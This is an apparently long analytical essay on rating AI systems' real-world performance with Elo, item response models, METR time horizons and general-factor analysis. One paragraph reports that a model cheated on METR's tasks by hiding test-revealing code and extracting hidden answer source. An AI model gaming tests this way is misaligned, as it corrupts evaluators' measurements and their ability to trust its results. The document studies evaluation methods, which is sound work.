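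Both tests can be right, but they suit different questions, and averaging their ratings would not answer either one. An employer deciding whether to have an AI draft a routine report should look at something like GDPval. The Remote Labor Index is closer to testing whether an AI can take over a freelancer's whole project.

### Which human?

Even on a fixed set of tasks, "human level" covers a range of ratings. In chess, the range is more than 1,500 points, from about 1,280 for a casual club player to 2,850 for Kasparov. A system rated 2,000 would beat most people who play but have little chance against a grandmaster. Real work probably has a wide range too, though nobody has measured it on an Elo scale. An organiser could set the human anchor at the median worker, a typical specialist or the best in the field.

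The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both compare AI with specialists. The Remote Labor Index's Upwork freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site and earned an average of $23,364, or about $10 an hour. GDPval's professionals came from well-paid occupations and had an average of 14 years' experience, according to systems-analysis.ru. Yet AI did far better against GDPval's professionals. This suggests that the type of work affects the rating more than the human's seniority does, at least on these two tests.

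Both tests also compare the AI with a different specialist in each field. No single freelancer could design the ring, compose the music and program the game as well as the specialists who did so for the index. Suppose a skilled person tried all 240 projects, and 5% of them were in their specialty. If they matched the reference on 80% of those and 2% of the rest, their overall rate would be about 6% and their rating about 520, nearly 200 points below Fable 5. These figures are invented, but they show how an AI could beat every individual across the whole index while losing to the relevant specialist on most projects. Comparing the AI with a team is right for a company that can hire any specialist it needs, but someone interested in how general an AI's abilities are would compare it with one person.

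A specialist would not necessarily get a rating of 1,000 either. The index has only one professional's work for each project, so it can't show how often a second, equally good professional would satisfy the evaluators. A competent freelancer might meet the brief as well as the original professional did on 80% of projects. Counting those projects as wins would give the freelancer a rating of about 1,240. An equally good AI would get the same rating, so an AI rated 1,000 could still be worse than the typical professional. Hiring a second professional for each project in a sample and evaluating their work the same way would fix this.

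The comparison also depends on how much time and money each side gets. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. That would buy about seven hours of a freelancer's time at the average rate implied by the index's prices, about $22 an hour. The average project took four times as long. Many freelancers would produce worse work under that limit, and some large projects would be impossible. An organiser could give both sides the same money or the same hours, or let each use what it normally would. The Remote Labor Index lets the professionals use what they normally would, since their work comes from jobs they had already finished. A client can then see what they would get by hiring a person, but can't separate the quality of the worker from the effect of the budget.

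Old work also keeps the human anchor stable, because the finished files will not improve. The freelancers had completed most of the projects with known dates within the previous five years. Freelancers themselves will improve, particularly those who use AI, so an AI could overtake the stored work and still lose to someone doing the same job today.

A future test could treat professionals who use the AI as a separate competitor. If a designer using Fable 5 beat Fable 5 alone on three projects out of four, the designer's contribution would be worth 191 points on those projects. If the two were rated equally, a client who paid for the designer would get no better work, even if the AI still lost to the best specialists.

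## Rating tasks by difficulty

An AI system can also earn a rating by attempting rated tasks instead of competing against another system or a professional. It wins if it completes the task and loses if it fails. Chess websites rate tactics puzzles this way, and LiveCodeBench Pro did something similar with Codeforces problems, though it took each problem's difficulty from human contestants. Item response models, which exam designers developed for people, estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together from the same results.

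A task's difficulty is more stable than a player's skill. If every AI system improved equally, their ratings against each other would stay the same, but their ratings against a fixed set of tasks would rise.

### A task as the opponent

For a system with rating R and a task with difficulty D,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

This is Elo's formula with the task's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. A system has a 50% chance of completing a task whose rating equals its own. Exam designers usually write the formula with e instead of 10 and leave out the 400, which changes only the size of the unit. One of their units is about 174 Elo points.

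Suppose systems X and Y attempt three tasks, 30 times each.

| Task | X completes | X's odds | Y completes | Y's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 | 4 to 1 | 15 | 1 to 1 |
| Middle | 20 | 2 to 1 | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Hard | 15 | 1 to 1 | 6 | 1 to 4 |

X's odds are four times Y's on every task, so X's rating is 400 × log10(4), or 241 points, above Y's. Both systems' odds halve from the easy task to the middle one and again from the middle task to the hard one, so each step adds 120 points of difficulty. If we set the easy task at 1000, the middle task is rated 1120 and the hard task 1241, while Y is rated 1000 and X 1241. These ratings reproduce all six results exactly. Real results never fit this well, so a computer has to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

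A third system, Z, attempts only the hard task and completes it 20 times out of 30. Its odds are 2 to 1, so its rating is 1361. From that rating we can predict, without running the test, that Z would complete the easy task about 27 times out of 30. A task that every system fails has no finite rating, just as a chess player who wins every game has none.

The method fails if different tasks are hard for different systems. If Y had completed the hard task 15 times, it would have matched X on that task but done much worse on the other two, and a single rating for each system could not represent that.

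### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions or tasks, is usually informative for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single benchmark can show progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by way of models that had taken several of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. The formula is

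score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(R − D)))

where R is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. With a slope of 1, the scores are 73% and 27%.

The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and test. They adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores matched the actual ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because one can add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This makes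 WinoGrande the anchor and also sets the size of the unit, as the number 400 does for Elo.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Since few people have an intuition for such numbers, Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which led in September 2026, at 167. The 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are about 0.7 of a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump and took 13 months, compared with 29 months for the full jump.

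As a rating of real-world performance, the index shares the faults of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues write that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They used average scores because results on individual questions were often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any result. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since a score near zero shows that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. None of the 179 test-takers is a person, so the scale doesn't show where human performance falls.

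### Separating software from compute

The index does give forecasters a version of R(A, C), the rating that developers can reach with given algorithms and compute. Ho and colleagues assume that

R = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Once k is known, a model's ability and compute determine its b, and the growth of b among the leading models measures software progress.

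Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. The researchers had three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This is twice the rate that Astral Codex Ten's retrospective reports for frontier algorithms, and far above the 1.3 that Cotra assumed. But the plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best algorithms of their time instead of the most capable models.

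The same figures bear on whether hardware or software contributes more. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better software alone would have added about 0.3, slightly more than half. The rest is what one would expect if compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. But the estimate for software ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths, which is too wide a range to settle the 2021 argument between Shulman and Steiner.

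The formula also assumes that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of ability. Ho and colleagues consider this the estimate's most serious shortcoming, and say they have too little data to test the assumption in detail. It fails badly in chess, as the matches between old and new engines showed.

A long series of ability estimates can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in April 2024, after which frontier ability rose 1.95 times as fast. But in simulations with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

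METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since examined whether AI research and development is accelerating at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the benchmark index that Anthropic uses has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the case closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

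### AGI-Elo

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rated individual test cases instead of whole benchmarks. It used six datasets covering vision, language and driving, with 7 to 20 competitors on each. Every competitor and test case starts with a rating of 1500 and a wide margin of uncertainty. In each match, one competitor attempts one case and receives a score between 0 and 1. Both ratings then change, by larger amounts while they are still uncertain. A competitor loses more points for failing an easy case than for failing a hard one.

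On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the 2012 network AlexNet has a rating of 1586 and at least an even chance of naming the object in 64% of the pictures. ConvNeXt-Large, from 2022, is rated 449 points higher, at 2035, and has at least an even chance on 85% of them.

Sun and colleagues also estimate how far AI is from "mastery" of each dataset. They define mastery as a given chance of success, such as 50% or 99%, on even the hardest case.

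| Dataset | Task | Best AI | Hardest case | Gap at 50% | Gap at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Naming the object in a picture | 2035 | 2390 | 355 | 1153 |
| COCO | Locating objects in a picture | 1746 | 2133 | 387 | 1185 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 2159 | 2446 | 287 | 1085 |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | 1940 | 2263 | 324 | 1122 |
| Waymo | Predicting how road users will move | 1690 | 2014 | 325 | 1123 |
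| NAVSIM | Planning a car's path | 2040 | 2273 | 233 | 1031 |

The gaps at 99% are larger than those at 50% but contain no extra information. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, or 798 Elo points, so every figure in the last column is the gap at 50% plus 798.

The gap at 50% depends only on the hardest case, which makes it unreliable. On a dataset of 50,000 pictures, the hardest are probably those that all 20 models got wrong. The results alone put no upper limit on the rating of such a picture. Its rating is finite here because it started at 1500 and played only 20 matches, and the gap to mastery would have grown if more models had failed on it. Some of these pictures may be mislabeled, in which case better models won't close the gap.

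Only the NAVSIM data include a human, through recordings of how people drove. The human rating is 2252, about 21 points below the hardest scene and 212 above the best AI. The score for each drive combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, keeping a safe time gap from other vehicles, and comfort. On the hardest scene, the ratings predict a score of 0.47 for the human and 0.21 for the best AI. This comparison properly places a human among AI systems because all of them attempted the same scenes under the same scoring rule, but it covers only one skill and six programs.

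The six datasets also have separate scales. The best driving program and the best image classifier are both rated near 2040, but this is a coincidence, because neither attempted the other's cases. Several language models took both MMLU and LiveCodeBench, so the method used for the Epoch Capabilities Index could have joined those two scales. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the gaps for language and programming will have changed a lot since then.

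### Hours of human work as the scale

METR's time horizon replaces these arbitrary units with hours. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives people with the right expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits, for each model,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

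where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. But METR doesn't estimate the difficulties from the AI results. It fixes them in advance from the human times, and fits only h and β.

A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of 16-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length halves its odds of success, which is a drop of 120 Elo points.

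METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long its tasks took people strongly predicted whether models at the time could do them. The models almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, and rarely completed those that took more than about four hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The horizon doesn't place the model above or below a person, because the scale uses human times to measure tasks and doesn't rate people. To rate people, METR would have to count how often they fail at tasks of each length, but the usual calculation averages only the successful human attempts.

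In early 2026 the horizons began to exceed what the tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the human times for those were more often guessed than measured.

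The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer, is even harder to interpret. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if the runs in which it cheated count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, a range of four and a half doublings. Another way of counting them gives 71 hours. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some intermediate submissions the model hid code that would reveal the tests it had to pass, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. When a model is this good at finding loopholes, somebody has to judge how its runs should count, even though automatic tests were supposed to provide a result that nobody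 could dispute, as in chess.

METR has added other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest in training a small language model on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

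### How well hours measure difficulty in software

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still take the same time to double.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, tested this by varying the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then have shorter times than they should, which would compress the top of the scale and make recent progress look slower than it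 was. The data needed to check this are not public.

A second problem is that doubling the human time may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat stretch, a model's horizon could grow quickly with little improvement in ability. The leading models are now well past that stretch, so the finding affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part.

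Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Elo claimed that chess ratings were such a scale. Fithian's result shows how human time can fail to be one, even within software.

Despite these faults, time horizons agree fairly well with the Epoch scale, which uses no human times. Ho and colleagues fitted

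horizon in minutes = e^(3.69R − 4.58)

and found that ability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. One unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40. At 0.55 units a year, horizons should double about every four months, though the paper's main text rounds this to five. Both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other work.

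### Freelance projects

Human time can serve as the difficulty scale only if work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, whose professionals had reported how long each project took them. It grouped the projects by human time and measured how often each AI's work was acceptable in each group. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and the time-horizon formula fitted the data poorly.

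The relation METR found would have been hard to miss, even though Claude Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects and GPT-5.5 on only 15. The Center for AI Safety reports that the human times follow a log-normal distribution. The median is 11.5 hours and the mean is 28.9, so a quarter of the projects took less than about five hours and a quarter took more than about 29. If each doubling of human time halved Fable 5's odds, its 38 successes would have included about 23 of the 60 shortest projects and one or two of the 60 longest. If length had no effect, they would have included nine or ten from each group. A much weaker effect of length could still go undetected with so few successes.

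The most likely explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. The Center for AI Safety cites transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as work that a professional can do quickly but AI still can't do. Current models can finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. A project may also be long because it is laborious, like drawing hundreds of similar frames, and a machine can do that sort of work easily.

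The index includes no writing projects, which may have flattened the line further. Many writing jobs are probably short and doable by AI, so leaving them out would have removed successes on short projects.

In OpenAI's measurements of its own research tasks, difficulty varies with both the length of a task and the kind of work involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length therefore made tasks about 80 Elo points harder. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. That difference is about 420 points, roughly the same as five doublings of length.

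Extending the line between OpenAI's two groups puts the 50% mark at roughly two hours, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle. He blames the selection of tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out the messiness of ordinary work, and finds that the gap is growing.

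The first part of his argument looks right, but the second is less clear. Naam measures the trend at 80% success, where OpenAI's figures grew slowly from June to October. At 50% success, the same extrapolation puts the March horizon at a little under one hour. That means the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is not far from METR's pace. Both horizons are rough because they lie near or beyond the edge of the published figures.

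This doesn't overturn the time horizons that METR measured on software tasks, where human time does predict success. The Center for AI Safety accepts that assumption for coding. But the time horizons can't be carried over to other work. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, produced acceptable work on 8% of freelance projects whose median length was almost the same. Anyone who forecasts that AI will be able to do any month-long or year-long job once the horizon reaches that length is relying on a relation between human time and AI success that failed the only time it was tested on a broad mix of work.

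Hours are still useful for measuring how much labour a success saves. AI succeeded about as often on long freelance projects as on short ones, so the share of working time it could take over is close to its automation rate.

A rating that covers such work would have to estimate each project's difficulty from the results, as AGI-Elo does for test cases. The Remote Labor Index doesn't have enough results for this yet. Even the best agent fails five out of six projects, and there is no way to rank the projects that every agent fails. The index also has only one professional per project, which is too few to estimate how difficult each project is for people. Attempts by more people would help, but they might show that the projects people find hardest are different from the ones AI fails, and then no single difficulty rating would be right for both.

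## Checking that one number is enough

A fitting program will turn almost any set of results into ratings, including results that one number per system can't describe. Anyone who publishes a rating for real-world performance should therefore test it before others rely on it. An Elo rating is a forecast of how comparisons will turn out, so the obvious first test is whether the forecast is right.

### Forecasting results left out of the fit

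The tester fits the ratings to some of the comparisons and uses them to forecast the rest. If the ratings give the favourite a 76% chance in each of 200 comparisons, favourites should win about 152 of them. The standard error is about six wins, so 130 wins would be a clear failure. The gaps between ratings are too wide if favourites win less often than forecast, and too narrow if they win more often. On the Remote Labor Index, professionals beat the agents more often than the published ratings implied, so the gaps were too narrow.

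The difficulty of the test depends on which results the tester sets aside. If the tester picks verdicts at random, the test is easy, because the same two systems have usually been compared on other tasks that stayed in the fit. Forecasting results between systems that have never been compared is harder, and forecasting results on a kind of work absent from the fit is harder still. A real-world rating has to pass the hardest version, since people will use it to predict performance on work that nobody has tested.

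Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran a test of this kind on OpenLLM Leaderboard scores, comparing two ways of estimating a model's abilities. The first compresses the benchmark scores directly into a few abilities. The second lets a model's size influence its abilities and allows for errors in measuring them. The second was more accurate at predicting scores on benchmarks not used to fit it. Kearns concludes that the first had adapted too closely to the benchmarks it was fitted on.

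A high correlation between two rankings can't replace this test. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) rates 167 language models and variants from 87,958 matches. Ratings fitted to one half of the prompts put the models in almost the same order as ratings fitted to the other half, with a correlation of 0.989, so the order doesn't depend much on which prompts the researchers used. But doubling every gap between the ratings would leave the correlation unchanged, even though it would make the forecasts much too confident.

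Forecasts can also fail because of how the organiser collected the results. For example, the selective submissions that Singh and colleagues criticised could make a leaderboard fail this test even if its judges were perfect.

### When results go in circles

Suppose rock, paper and scissors are three competitors, and each pair plays 100 games. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock, so each competitor wins 100 of its 200 games. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding ratings whose expected win totals match these, and three equal ratings match them exactly. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance in every game, although the winner is certain, and playing more games doesn't correct the error.

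Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use this case to show that many different sets of results lead to the same ratings, because only the totals matter. They also state exactly when one number per competitor is enough. For any three competitors,

odds that A beats B × odds that B beats C × odds that C beats A = 1

In Elo points, the three gaps must add up to zero.

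Results can break this rule even when they contain no cycles. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 at each step, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the order of the three is right but the forecast is wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games typically have a consistent order of players, but that the gaps between them aren't additive.

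Cycles can arise even when no one adapts their strategy to a particular opponent. For example, a perfect judge might score the work of three freelancers. A always delivers work worth 3 points. B delivers work worth 5 points on 40% of projects and 2 on the rest. C delivers work worth 4 points on 60% of projects and 1 on the rest. A beats B on 60% of projects, B beats C on 64%, and C beats A on 60%. Elo would rate B about nine points above A, making B the slight favourite even though A usually wins. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) describes a set of four dice, invented by Bradley Efron, that also beat one another in a cycle. A steady worker and an erratic one could easily be part of such a cycle.

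With 100 comparisons per pair, the freelancers' three gaps would add up to about 240 points, with a standard error of about 62, so the tester would probably detect the problem. Counting cycles is less reliable. If three systems are equally good, the winner of each pairing is random, and two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle, so a quarter of such trios will look cyclic by chance.

#### A rating with more than one number

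Balduzzi and colleagues handle cycles by giving each competitor some extra numbers that describe its style. In the simplest version there are two, x and y, and the forecast uses

gap = R_A − R_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

instead of the plain difference in ratings. The following values would work for rock, paper and scissors.

| Competitor | Rating R | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1000 | 30 | 0 |
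| Scissors | 1000 | −15 | 26 |
| Paper | 1000 | −15 | −26 |

For rock against scissors, the ratings cancel out and the style term is 30 × 26 − 0 × (−15) = 780 points, which gives rock a 99% chance of winning. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same result.

The researchers tried this on seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle. In this table, "value" is a version of AlphaGo that relies on a network trained to judge who is ahead, and "policy" is a version that relies on one trained to suggest moves.

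| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo forecast | Forecast with style numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, and the extended rating gave the right one in all three. Some of this improvement is automatic, because eight programs form only 28 pairs and the extended rating adds 16 numbers to fit them. The comparison also seems to use the same results that the ratings were fitted to. Anyone adding style numbers to a real-world rating should first show that these numbers improve forecasts of results left out of the fit.

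#### Where cycles are most common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The top is widest around the middle, where many styles of play beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows towards the top because few styles do well against the strongest opponents, and towards the bottom because few lose to everything.

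To test this, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs for most of the games, varying how far ahead each one searched and including some that tried to lose. They found the mix of programs that no other mix could beat on average, removed those programs, and repeated this with the rest. The size of each removed group indicates how much cycling there is at that level. All nine real games they tested, including Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II, had roughly the expected shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in real chess data.

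This is good news for rating very strong systems at games, but it may not carry over to business or science. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games have this shape because people enjoy and keep playing the ones that reward practice and offer a variety of styles, but nobody chose the economy for these qualities. The researchers also found the opposite pattern in Blotto, a game in which two generals divide their troops among several battlefields. The groups in Blotto kept growing as skill increased, because strong players have to be unpredictable. Competition between firms that divide a budget among several contested markets may be more like Blotto than chess.

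#### Cycles that come from the judge

When a judge decides the winner, inconsistent judgments can cause a cycle. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), model judges often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and earlier research found more of these cycles when the items were close in quality. This matters most for a benchmark that compares every system with a single reference system, because a different reference could then produce a different order.

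*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a remedy on 20 models by comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to the verdicts. The resulting order had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.81 for AlpacaEval 2.0, an existing benchmark with a model judge. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the correlations rose to 0.96 and 0.95. Correcting for length therefore helped more than comparing every pair, which suggests that the judge's consistent bias was a bigger problem than its cycles.

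### Adding copies and changing the mix of tasks

If results break the rule about gaps, a system's rating depends on which other systems are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with three systems in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have equal ratings. If a developer then enters an exact copy of C, A has two opponents that it nearly always loses to, and B has two that it nearly always beats. If each pair meets equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit now puts B about 180 points above A, which implies that B has a 74% chance of beating A, when the real chance is 1%. The simpler calculation in their paper, *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, averages the logarithms of the odds and puts B 400 points ahead.

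If the gaps between ratings had added up properly, copies would have changed only the margins of error. A tester can therefore check whether the gaps add up by removing one developer's models at a time, fitting the ratings again, and seeing whether the gaps between the remaining systems change by more than chance allows. Changes of anchor, such as those on GDPval-AA, are harmless in themselves because they move every rating by the same amount.

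The same test can be run on tasks by leaving out one category of work at a time. A real-world rating is likely to do poorly on this test. For example, adding writing projects to the Remote Labor Index could raise Claude Fable 5's rating by hundreds of points. The organiser should publish each category's rating and weight along with the total.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which chooses the weights automatically. It finds the mix of systems that no other mix can beat on average, and rates each system by its results against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it picks the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In the example with three systems, each has a weight of one third. If C were copied, C and its copy would split C's third, so the ratings would stay equal.

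When systems are tested on tasks, the method looks for the hardest mix of tasks and the mix of systems that does best on it. The researchers applied it to results from 54 Atari games, with 20 entrants including a human player. The human tied for first place, although researchers had described several of the programs as better than human. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the collection of games favoured the programs. The method always gives the same score to every entrant in the winning mix, so the tie itself means little, but the human's place in that mix shows that the programs had not beaten people on all the skills tested.

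Nash averaging seems a poor choice for a rating of real-world performance. It favors tasks that separate the current systems, while an economist would favor tasks that take up many hours of paid work. It can also be unstable. In one of the researchers' own examples, an arbitrarily small change in the results lowers one system's score by the equivalent of 260 Elo points. Weighting tasks by hours or wages would be easier to explain, although somebody would still have to defend the choice.

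### How many abilities the scores contain

One rating for many kinds of work makes sense only if systems that are better at one kind tend to be better at the others. AI models show this pattern on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

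Researchers summarise such patterns by looking for a general factor, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In recent studies, one factor explains most of this variation.

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on a different collection.
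- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

A factor that explains 75% of the variance in scores leaves 25% unexplained. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the unexplained part still has half the standard deviation of the original scores. Two models with the same general score can therefore differ noticeably on a particular benchmark.

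#### What the general factor leaves out

The remaining differences have some structure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, smaller factor that was only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, a profile that Epoch AI associates with Anthropic's Claude models. In Krakauer's data, models that do unusually well at competition mathematics for their general level also tend to do well on hard science questions, and those that do unusually well at school arithmetic tend to do well at writing short programs. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor explains almost all the variation on two broad benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, but much less on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

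Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor explains 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to estimate this share, because chance would typically produce a first factor of roughly 60% even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample can't confirm a second factor. When he pooled the models, adding them one at a time, the general factor's share stayed above 90%.

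Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks become negatively correlated once he removes the general factor, and he takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath it. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of how the factor is calculated. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in it, so what is left of a model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. That alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that remain positively correlated are better evidence of separate abilities.

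The first test, forecasting, is the best way to decide how many ratings to publish. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* finds that up to three factors are larger than one would expect in random data, and uses three. In some cases, using either two factors or more than three gave better predictions. Epoch AI says its Capabilities Index relies on the over-simplified assumption that one number can describe a model.

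#### Why the human general factor is a poor guide

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Krakauer, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Different sets of tests rank people on this factor in nearly the same order, and it helps predict job performance. Researchers still disagree about whether it reflects one underlying ability or many overlapping ones.

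The percentage depends on who takes the tests, so the higher percentages for AI don't show that its intelligence is more general than ours. If we tested children aged 4 to 16 together, one factor would explain much more than it does among adults, because almost all abilities rise with age during those years. The same applies to AI models released over several years, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will show higher correlations for this reason. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share explained by one factor in his data fell from 90% to 77%.

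Model size has the same effect, and controlling for release date doesn't remove it, because developers release large and small models in the same month. Kearns found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to be mostly a proxy for size. Human populations have nothing comparable, so psychologists' methods don't account for it. AI models also share much of their training data, and developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together without a common ability that extends to new kinds of work.

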